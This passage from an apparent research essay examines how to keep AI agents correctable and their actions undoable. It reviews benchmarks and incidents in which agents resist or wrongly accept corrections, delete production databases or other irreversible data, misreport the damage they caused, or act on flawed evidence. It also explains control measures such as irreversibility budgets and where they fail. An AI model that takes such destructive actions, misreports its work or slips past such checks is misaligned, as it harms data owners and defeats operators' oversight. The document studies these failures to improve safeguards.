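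These results are better evidence about the agent's competence than about whether it resists correction. The interruptions gave the agent information it needed, and nothing in its evidence contradicted them. In the comparison runs, the agent never received that information, so the benchmark can't separate the difficulty of handling an interruption from the difficulty of the task. For Opus 4.5, an added requirement turned a success into a failure in only one of the 165 tasks.

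Late interruptions didn't seem to hurt Opus 4.5. It succeeded in 47% of tasks when the interruption came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. The paper reports that weaker models did worse with late interruptions, but its figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical in every category at three of the four interruption points. That looks like a copying error, so the comparison is hard to trust.

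The models are also about a year old, and newer ones probably handle these updates better. Even if they do, the engineer still wouldn't know what an agent does when it has evidence against the correction.

### Clinging to an earlier conclusion

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model would change its answers to questions about the latitude of cities after receiving advice. The model chose between two answers, received advice with a stated accuracy, and then chose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. When the model received no new information, seeing its first answer left it about 21 percentage points too confident.

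The same model also overreacted to criticism. When it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would. Even advice no better than a coin toss usually made it switch answers, unless it started out more than about 77% confident. These results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small model, but GPT-4o showed both biases too.

An agent running overnight can see its earlier conclusions throughout its log. The engineer could give a fresh copy of the model the raw counts, without the words "copy complete", and ask it for a new judgment.

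Presenting an agent's conclusion as coming from another source may also help. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and attributed it, word for word, to a user, a tool or a memory file. In 10 of 12 experiments, the model explicitly rejected the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often with the best source label. Each experiment used only 30 problems. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the method makes mistakes easier to see but doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate.

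Longer tasks offer more chances to ignore evidence. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran research agents more than 25,000 times. In 68% of the records of their reasoning, the agents failed to use evidence they had gathered. They revised a belief after evidence refuted it in only 26% of the records, but this figure is harder to interpret because an agent whose first idea was right had nothing to revise. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, so newer agents may differ.

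The order of the evidence can matter too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that, in simulated court cases, larger models discounted weak later evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence. An agent could similarly discount an engineer's short message after hours of successful reports. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models gave new data too much weight when searching for good experimental conditions.

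### Giving way to a mistaken person

Teaching agents to accept every correction would expose good work to bad corrections. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks. In each task, an agent with correct work to protect received a message falsely blaming it for a later problem. The agent couldn't disprove the accusation from the files available, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

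| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognized that there was no replacement and that removing the setting would disable secure connections to the site, but it removed the setting anyway. Stronger models in particular often did damage after finding the evidence that supported their work, so better reasoning alone may not solve this problem.

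Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all corrections would get a perfect score. A low damage rate therefore doesn't show that an agent would listen to an engineer who was right.

The same failure can happen in a much simpler task. In *KC-Bench* (2026), some agents correctly worked out that a phone number was out of use, but models such as GPT-5.1 used it after the user kept insisting.

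Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own and was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a more credible source, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

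The researchers then disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two smaller models, choosing weights that supported deference to users. The models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when those sources were right. Training an agent to disagree with mistaken users may therefore make it less likely to accept good corrections.

These quiz results don't predict how an agent treats its own work. Sonnet 5 deferred to users far more than Opus 5 did in Shapira and colleagues' test, yet it damaged less work when Mao and colleagues falsely accused it. A company would have to test its agent on corrections to the actual job.

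### Measuring the response and the disagreement

Sahoo proposes a measure for correction absorption and another for belief resistance. The Correction Impact Ratio compares the change the operator got with the change the operator wanted:

CIR = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

Suppose the agent plans to move 500 disputed accounts and the engineer tells it to leave them all in place. If it leaves 200 and moves 300, the correction prevented 200 of the 500 planned moves, a ratio of 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the correction fully worked, and a ratio near 0 means the agent carried out nearly all of its original plan despite the correction.

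The ratio doesn't reflect which accounts the agent moved. An agent that leaves 499 of the 500 in place scores 0.998, even if the one it moves is the account that a court needs. Sahoo's overall control score also caps this component at 1, so an agent that leaves 5,000 accounts in place scores 1 on it, although the engineer asked for only 500.

The Epistemic Divergence Index records the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any of the questions they are monitoring:

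EDI = max |agent's confidence − operator's confidence|

If the agent is 99% sure that the copy is complete and the engineer is 30% sure, the gap is 0.69. If they also differ by 0.10 on whether the old system is healthy, the index is 0.69, the larger of the two gaps.

The index measures disagreement, not error, so it would also be 0.69 if the copy were complete and the engineer had misread the log. A high value justifies counting the records again, but not assuming that the agent is wrong.

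Sahoo's drone example shows how the two problems can combine. False sensor data suggests that there is a valuable target near a river crossing, and the commander tells the drones to disregard it. The drone that had collected the most evidence from the falsified source acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, a ratio of 0.4. After a reset of the contested belief, its ratio on a later test command is 0.88. Sahoo made up these numbers for illustration, so they don't show that a reset would work this well.

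### Confidence and the source of a belief

Calibrated confidence would help the engineer judge how much evidence the agent needs. An agent is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. But an agent can be calibrated overall and still fail when its source is corrupted. If one copying job in 200 has a broken tally, an agent that always reports 99.5% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it reports the same confidence on the night when the records are missing.

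Recording the source of each belief addresses the example more directly. If the harness labels all three reports with the tally they used, it can count them as one. Ordinary software should probably do the counting, given how Gemini reacted to a note about a shared source.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a defence that limits how much an agent can trust a claim based on its source, however convincing it sounds. A flood of false reports succeeded 0% of the time against this defence and 100% of the time against simple memory systems. The defence requires every conclusion drawn from a source to keep a label identifying that source. If the agent writes "copy verified" in a summary without the label, the bad evidence looks like a new report.

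A record of sources also helps people find out why an agent changed its mind, or why it didn't. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. In its tests, planning alone did not lead agents to revise their beliefs explicitly, so designers may need to require this step.

### Resetting what the agent believes

Sahoo's partial belief reset returns a contested belief to a neutral starting point and rebuilds it from approved sources. In the example, the agent goes back to 50% and counts the records again. But if the faulty tally is still approved, the same three reports will bring the agent back to 99.9%.

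The agent may also have drawn other conclusions from the false one, for example that it can delete the backups or that the customer emails are accurate. *MemShift* (2026) separates detecting a bad memory from repairing what depends on it. It cites Jon Doyle's 1979 work on truth maintenance, which withdraws a belief when its justification fails. A language-model agent is harder to repair this way if it hasn't recorded which conclusions depend on which evidence.

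A full reset returns everything the agent believes about the job to an earlier baseline. This removes the false belief, but also everything useful the agent has learned since, such as which accounts the lawyer has put on hold. If disagreement alone triggers the reset, a mistaken engineer can erase an accurate belief.

There is little evidence on how well resets work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll memory back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also lists recovery from contaminated evidence as an open problem.

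### Making the agent defer

An agent can follow an operator's correction while still believing it is mistaken. Sahoo would require agents to defer to explicit overrides unless doing so would break a built-in safety limit. The agent would still have to report its disagreement and the evidence for it.

*Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes how a server could enforce part of this. When a user changes a task, the software running the agent chooses a new plan. The server then revokes the old plan's authority, so its remaining output can't affect anything, but keeps work that both plans can use. This stops an agent from continuing the old plan after promising to follow the new one. But if the agent bases the new plan on the same bad reports, it may schedule the same deletion again.

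Corrections also need to arrive early. In a test of agents that assign work to other agents, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action. When the correction came afterwards, risk spread in 56.5% of tasks, even though the agent in charge eventually changed its decision.

An agent that always defers to its operator will act on all of the operator's mistakes. As in the off-switch game, deferring is a good policy only when the person's judgment is good enough. Always deferring also gives control to anyone who can pass as the operator. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, a user's mere claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own result did. Checking a digital signature can keep out impostors, but it can't show that the real operator is right.

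The best compromise is probably to treat corrections according to the damage they could do. If the engineer tells the agent to hold the deletion, the agent should hold it and explain why it disagrees. If the engineer tells it to delete records that have passed every check, the agent should ask for evidence or a second person's approval. Holding usually leaves more time to find out who is right, though it isn't always safe, since the old system might be failing.

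Mao and colleagues tested safeguards along these lines with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without safeguards, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. The rate fell to 13.2% with a written rule requiring new evidence before any reversal, and to 11.9% with software that held back destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. An impostor could still get past the software by confirming twice. Because all the accusations were false, the test couldn't measure how often either safeguard would block a correction that was right.

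An agent can also stop and say what it needs. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that benchmarks reward agents for proceeding without the information or permission they need. They propose that the agent be held from taking its next action while it names what is missing and suggests how to get it. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced this pause blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and kept 75% to 92% of authorized scenarios usable. In the overnight move, the agent would ask for a direct count of both databases before deleting anything.

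### What each view would do

People who think engineering can maintain control argue that the agent's opinion matters less if software enforces the correction. Software enforcement works well for "don't delete the old copies", because the harness can withdraw the agent's permission to delete them. It works less well for "don't imply in the emails that the disputed accounts are closed", because the agent has to understand and apply that instruction itself.

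Supporters of corrigibility want an agent that can disagree openly and still accept correction. They would need training that makes agents more likely to follow good corrections but no more likely to follow bad ones. Shapira and colleagues describe this as an open goal.

Skeptics of real-time human control would point out that the engineer may not know who is right either, and has only 90 seconds at 2:00 a.m. to find out. They would rely on a rule set beforehand, such as stopping the deletion whenever the record counts differ.

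Researchers could compare these answers by varying three things in a copy of the overnight move: whether the agent's reports share a source, whether the correction is right, and whether it comes from the engineer or an impostor. If a trained agent followed nearly all the engineer's good corrections and few of the others, the case for corrigibility would be much stronger. If it tended to follow both good and bad corrections, or neither, the company would need outside safeguards. Researchers could test those safeguards in the same eight combinations to see whether they made the agent's beliefs irrelevant. They should also ask the engineers, before the window closes, how sure they are of each correction. If the engineers can't tell their good corrections from their bad ones, the company needs a rule it can apply without asking them.

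## Can the agent's steps be undone, and can the irreversible ones be recognised in time?

When there is disagreement about a deletion, holding it is usually safer, because the engineer can still delete the old records tomorrow but can't choose to keep them once the agent has deleted them. The deletion is a commitment, meaning a step that limits what can be done later. If the company knew beforehand which of the agent's 1,200 tool calls were commitments, it could let the others run and save the engineer's attention for those few.

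### Degree, cost and the power to undo

Many steps fall between reversible and irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes. The examples here are from the overnight move.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Counting the records |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Changing a setting after saving its old value |
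| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Renting extra storage that the company can cancel for a fee |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking staff out of the old system |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Emailing customers |

A step is restorable only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, whoever is acting already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup that only the cloud provider's staff can restore therefore doesn't make a step restorable.

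Classifying an agent's steps by how far they can be undone gives little indication of how much harm they cause. A company that wrongly pays a supplier $1 million may get it all back, while an email sent with a misspelled name is irreversible but hardly matters.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses a simpler test, counting a step as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help. Deleting a file from another company's storage therefore counts as irreversible, even if that company has a backup. This is a sensible rule for planning, because an engineer who needs the file back in the middle of the night can't be sure the other company will answer.

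Restoring the old state doesn't always undo a violation. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) considers agents that change records without the required authorization. Resetting the field brings back the old value, but the agent still acted without authorization.

### Five kinds of commitment

| Commitment | In the overnight move | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed data | The agent deletes records that have no copy | A surviving copy, or someone who can re-create the data |
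| Disclosed information | It emails one customer's address to another | Nothing works once the recipient has read it |
| Payment | It pays a contractor twice | A refund from the contractor, or the bank's help |
| Promise to a third party | It tells customers that the new system will open at eight | The customers' agreement, or compensation |
| Other people's reliance | A customer cancels another service because of the email | Action by people the company doesn't control |

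One tool call can make several commitments. The email to customers discloses information, makes a promise and gives people something to rely on. That reliance grows with time. A correction sent at 2:15 a.m. reaches most customers before they have read the original email, but by noon some will have acted on it.

Undoing an agent's step can also destroy work done after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second writer edited a file after an agent had changed it. Reversing the agent's change by restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

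The company would face the same problem if it restored a snapshot taken at 2:00 a.m. Suppose customers start using the new system at 8:00 a.m. and place 40 orders an hour. Restoring the snapshot at noon would erase 160 orders.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why it can be better to postpone an irreversible step, using the example of developing a natural area. If development is irreversible and waiting would bring better information about the area's value, developing now also gives up the chance to decide later with that information. This loss counts against developing now even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk.

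Suppose there is a 2% chance that the copy of the customer records is incomplete, in which case deleting the originals would cost the company $100,000. Keeping the old system for one more day costs $500, and keeping it permanently costs $10,000. If someone counts the copied records and finds some missing while the originals still exist, copying the missing ones costs $1,000.

| Choice | Expected cost |
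|---|---|
| Delete tonight | 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 |
| Never delete | $10,000 |
| Wait a day, count the records, then decide | $500 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $520 |

A company that compares only the first two choices will delete tonight. The third choice costs $1,480 less, and this saving is the value of keeping the option open.

Waiting is valuable because of the count. If the company waited a day without counting, it would pay $500 and still face the same risk, for a total of $2,500. Waiting is also not worthwhile if the chance of missing records is below about 0.5%. It can also commit the company, for example if its licence for the old system expires at eight.

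### How reasonable steps add up

An agent can make a large commitment through steps that each seem reasonable. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes how this happened in February 2026 to the platform behind his online courses.

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Claude Code. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing everything it manages. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice.

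The file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of what already existed and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates and fetched the file. The agent loaded the file without him noticing, then suggested using Terraform to delete what it had created. Grigorev thought that was logical and let the agent go ahead. But the loaded file listed the live course platform, so the command destroyed the platform, along with a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

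The last command might have removed only duplicates if the agent hadn't loaded the old file first, and loading that file was harmless until the agent ran the command. Someone reviewing each step separately could have approved both.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that a bad step early in a job can also limit which corrections are possible later, so the damage includes everything the agent can no longer put right.

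### Sahoo's irreversibility budget

Sahoo's answer to accumulating steps in *The Controllability Trap* is a budget. Each tool call *a* gets an irreversibility score ι(*a*) from 0, for a fully reversible step such as reading a database, to 1, for a fully irreversible one. The scores add up as the agent works:

*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

When the total irreversibility score of its calls reaches the budget *B*, the agent pauses until a person authorizes it to continue. It must also present its planned calls with their projected scores, because an agent with a total of 0.9 and a budget of 1 could otherwise make a fully irreversible call before the total triggered a pause.

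A budget works well when harms add up. If each wrong email does about the same damage, 20 do about 20 times as much, so limiting the number of emails limits the damage.

Adding up the scores of separate deletions can understate their combined harm. Suppose deleting an original record while a copy exists scores 0.3, since the company loses only its spare. Deleting the copy while the original exists also scores 0.3. If the agent does both, the record is gone, but the total is 0.6, well below a budget of 1.

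Higher scores don't solve the problem. The overnight job requires the agent to delete 200,000 originals, so the budget must allow 200,000 deletions. If deleting a copy uses as much of the budget as deleting an original, the agent could also delete both versions of 100,000 records. That would destroy half the company's customer data but produce the same total as finishing the job.

Sahoo adds a collective budget for groups of agents. In the paper's example, eight drones each have a budget of 5, but the group has a budget of 25, so it has to pause before all eight reach their own limits. The collective budget wouldn't catch the two deletions either, because they would still total 0.6 if one agent deleted the original and another deleted the copy.

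The remedy is to score each call by what would remain afterwards. The first deletion still scores 0.3. The second scores 1 because no version of the record would be left. The total of 1.3 exceeds the budget. The software has to check that the other version exists and delete this one in a single operation. Otherwise, two agents could check at the same moment, each find the other's version still there, and both go ahead.

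Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check that works partly like this. Before an agent changes anything, the check looks for a way to undo the change given the current state of the database. It scores a sequence of steps by its hardest step to undo, so one irreversible step is enough to block the sequence. In the overnight move, it would allow the first deletion and could refuse the second. But the tested version doesn't simulate the state after each planned step, so two deletions proposed together might both pass.

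The check raised the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of task. On airline bookings, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18, but stronger models often did worse with the check. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm the check prevented.

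### Can anyone tell beforehand?

Both a budget and a check depend on somebody classifying the agent's steps correctly. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a classification of 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed 150 of them with an AI system's help. Of the 148 ratings Sufi made, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change, and others were about who could reverse it. Since Sufi was a co-author and mostly approved the AI's suggestions, the exercise can't show which ratings were right.

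Tool makers often supply their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their draft for 481 tools, and found differences for 118. For 20 tools, the agent could have proceeded under the maker's labels but would have needed approval under the draft.

The same action can also be reversible in one situation and not in another. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The standard way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, worked in ordinary cases. But when the change completed a merge of two versions, undoing it lost the information Git needs to resume the merge.

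Some irreversible actions look like harmless reading. For example, an agent's request for a web page can pass private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Asking for approval before every change would have stopped the agent at that action in 18 of them. A rule that also treated web requests as possible disclosures once the agent had read data would have stopped it in all 29.

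A more reliable way to classify a step as reversible or irreversible is to try undoing it on a copy of the system. This test can show that a classification is wrong before the live run.

### Correcting the record and correcting the world

After a mistake, an engineer may want to clean up the agent's log before letting it continue. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which people can always roll back by cutting its history short, from its changes to the world, which they can only partly roll back. If the agent has deleted records, for example, resetting its beliefs doesn't restore them.

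Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history and the world disagree. In the first experiment, agents had to look up the right values and enter them in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent entered a wrong value. They left that value in place, changed only the history, and had another model take over. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries, usually three, that were correct at the end.

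| History that the next model saw | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original, including the mistake | 50% |
| The original plus a neutral note | 51% |
| The original plus a truthful note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. The model may have skipped an entry that the history marked as done. But about two-thirds of the loss from the rewritten history was on other entries, and the researchers can't explain that.

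The truthful note flagged the wrong value and gave the correct one. When the researchers only flagged the wrong value, they found no clear effect. An engineer who writes "the count is wrong" may therefore help much less than one who writes "188,000 records arrived, and these 12,000 are missing."

In the second experiment, the agents worked with simulated everyday apps. The researchers froze 65 runs just after the agent had changed a database. They either kept the change or removed it, and told the next model that the change had either succeeded or failed. The table shows how often the model then completed the whole task.

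| | Told that the change succeeded | Told that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

When the change was absent, a false report of success cut the success rate from 45% to 28%. A false report of failure also did damage, because models repeated work that was already done, which for a payment would mean paying twice. Where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report.

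The main results come from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers also tested six other models in the second experiment, and the effect of the report clearly depended on the true state in six of the eight models. But the two reports differed in more than whether they were true, which may account for part of the result. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's normal reply.

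The researchers chose the errors and edits, so the experiments don't show how often histories fail to match the world in practice. But mismatches do arise without intervention. In 393 of the 1,350 runs that supplied the first experiment's cases, the agent declared itself finished while a wrong value that its own tools had confirmed was still in place.

Changing an agent's log does not undo what the agent did. Suppose an agent moving 200,000 customer records to a new system deletes 12,000 that were never copied, and an engineer changes the log to say that all 200,000 are in the new system. The next agent would have no reason to look for the missing ones and might invite 12,000 customers to log in to accounts that don't exist. The engineer should leave the mistake in the log and add a note saying which records are missing and where a backup might be.

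### What people recovered

Grigorev's automated backups disappeared together with his database, in which one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and Amazon's staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

PocketOS also depended on its provider, Railway, to recover all its data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the firm's ordinary backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used did not.

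The delay that Railway then added covers the deletion of a whole storage volume, but not of the data inside it. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer asked for help after a command inside a running database destroyed its contents. The post doesn't say whether an agent was involved. A reply explained that Railway's safeguards didn't apply because the volume itself was intact, so the data couldn't be restored without the customer's own backup.

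Other owners recovered less. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups saved only part of the data after Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

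People can't safely rely on an agent's own account of the damage to judge what they can recover. A user of Replit's coding agent said in Fortune (2025) that the agent had wrongly reported deleting his database, and that he should have challenged the report.

These cases are too few to show how often recovery succeeds. But both full recoveries relied on a copy that the agent couldn't access and only the provider's staff could restore. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest automated backup and runs a query to check that it works.

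### Five engineering responses

A trial run shows what an agent would do before the agent acts. The company can run the whole move on a copy of its data, or have the agent list its planned changes for the engineer to review, as Railway does with its "staged changes". The trial should use an account with no access to the live system, since an agent can confuse the live system with the copy. A trial run can't show how customers will react to an email.

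Snapshots protect data only if the company takes them before the data is deleted, because nobody can reconstruct a database from the command that deleted it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds each tool in three parts, which save what an undo will need, carry out the step, and reverse it if necessary. External emails and payments can't be reversed, so the system holds them until every agent ahead in the queue has committed its work.

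Such a delay works for every kind of commitment, but only until it ends. The contents of an email in an outbox haven't reached anyone, and a queued payment hasn't left the account.

Spending caps limit a loss but don't reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for steps that the company can compensate for at a known cost. The company could also cap emails, for example by having the agent stop after the first 100 customers until the engineer has read a few of the messages. A cap is less useful when a few actions could cause most of the harm, because disclosing one address can do more damage than sending 99 clumsy greetings.

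Compensating actions come from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into smaller ones, which they called a saga. Each small transaction *T* has a compensating transaction *C*. If the saga fails after step *j*, the system works backwards:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For one customer, the agent might create an account in the new system, redirect the customer's login and send an email. If the redirect fails, the agent restores the old login and closes the new account. The email should come last, because the agent can compensate for it only by sending another email saying the first was wrong.

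Compensation doesn't restore the past exactly, since other people may have seen the intermediate steps. It can also fail. If ten compensating actions each independently work 99% of the time, all ten will work only about 90% of the time.

| Response | Destroyed data | Disclosed information | Payments | Promises and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Shows what the agent would delete | Shows who would receive what | Shows the amounts | Shows the message, but not people's reactions |
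| Snapshot | Restores it, if out of the agent's reach | No help | No help | No help |
| Delay | Prevents it until the delay ends | The same | The same | The same |
| Cap | Limits how much the agent can delete | Limits the number of recipients | Limits the total | Limits how many people it affects |
| Compensating action | Works only if a copy survives | No help | Works if the payee or bank cooperates | Helps in part |

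None of these responses can take back information once an outsider has read it, or fully undo what people have done because they relied on a mistake. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that software clearly mark such effects and never offer an undo button for them. An engineer who believes every step can be undone may approve steps too easily.

Even reversible effects have received little research. *Always-On Agents* reports that few systems provide memory rollback, and that undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions is even rarer.

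### Should rules govern commitment instead of autonomy?

In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue for regulating an agent's commitment, meaning how consequential and irreversible an action is and how far it rules out alternatives. They argue that regulating how independently the agent acts misses the main source of harm. In their view, an agent that understands its situation poorly should take only reversible steps, and stop or scale back when new evidence contradicts its understanding.

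The argument applies to the overnight move. An agent can copy records all night without supervision and do little harm. Requiring it to ask permission for every call would not prevent it from destroying the data if a tired engineer approved the wrong one. Limiting commitment would mean adding safeguards to the deletion and the emails, but not to the copying.

But a rule about commitment works only if somebody recognises the commitments, and the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's classes suggest that this is often hard. Autonomy is easier to observe, since anyone can count the calls an agent makes between approvals. It also affects the risk directly, because an agent that makes 1,000 apparently reversible calls without review has more chances to combine two of them destructively than one that makes ten.

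Kaur, Lyu and Shah report no experiment, and they leave open how to measure whether an agent understands enough to act. They want evaluators to judge whether a commitment was justified when the agent made it, because a reckless deletion may turn out well by luck. A company can't yet apply that part of the proposal as a rule, but it can already hold irreversible steps for review.

Such a rule won't necessarily reduce the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded harmless runs, mostly of customer-service tasks. Their rule would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under a rule that requires approval before every change. It might reduce interruptions in a job like the overnight move if most of the changes are easy to undo.

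An experiment could compare the two approaches on a copy of the company's systems. Under one rule, the agent would need approval after every 120 calls, whatever they were. Under the other, it could freely make calls that could be undone but would need approval for any others. The job would be designed so that both rules led to about ten approval requests. Some runs should include hidden irreversible effects, such as a deletion that triggers an email, or two deletions that destroy a record only if both are made.

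After each run, a separate team would try to restore everything and note what it couldn't recover, what the recovery cost and whose help it needed. If the commitment rule left much less permanent damage for the same number of requests, companies would have good reason to adopt it. If most of the damage came from calls that the rule had classed as restorable, they would still need to limit how long an agent can work without review.

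## Does anyone who could stop the agent know that it is their job?

A company that holds every irreversible step for review can still lose its records if nobody reviews those steps. Suppose software detects the 12,000 missing records at 2:00 a.m. and alerts the on-call engineer, a database administrator, a security analyst, the head of IT and the new system's supplier. Any of them could have the deletion stopped, but each may assume that someone else is already doing it, a problem known as diffusion of responsibility.

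A responsibility gap arises after the harm, when nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. Either problem can occur without the other. If all five people ignore the alert, there is diffusion but no gap, because each could fairly take some of the blame. If a lone engineer does everything possible and the agent deletes the records in a way nobody could have predicted, there may be a gap without diffusion.

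### Five listeners and one emergency

John Darley and Bibb Latané tested diffusion of responsibility directly in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until one speaker, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Each participant believed either that they alone could hear it or that one or four other people could hear it too. They could not tell how anyone else was reacting.

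| Listeners, including the participant | Reported it before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is a calculation, because each session had only one real listener, and it assumes that listeners decide independently. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. That is almost the same as the chance with one listener who believes nobody else can help. If all five were as likely to act as the lone listener, the chance would be above 99.9%. By this estimate, the company gains almost nothing by alerting five people instead of one.

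The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 participants, and a seizure is much more upsetting than a database alert. But a shared alert channel is like the intercom in that each recipient knows others have the message but can't see whether they are acting on it.

Even when there is a stop button, people may not know it is their job to press it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Some riders tried to help, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the button, or may not have thought it was theirs to press.

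Such cases aren't typical. Perez also cites research in which Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easier to recognize than an agent about to delete the wrong records, which looks much like one about to delete the right ones.

### Does working with an AI weaken a person's sense of duty?

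People might also leave intervening to the AI, though the available experiments suggest that they at least don't assign it the responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies comparing a person who works with an AI to a person who works with another human. In one, 602 participants considered wrongdoing in processing bank loans. When the harm was serious, they gave the person about 66 points of responsibility out of 100 if the teammate was an AI, and about 51 if the teammate was human. The proposed explanation is that people see the AI as less autonomous.

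*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern even when the two roles were swapped. When a person had moderate freedom in carrying out a task, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25.

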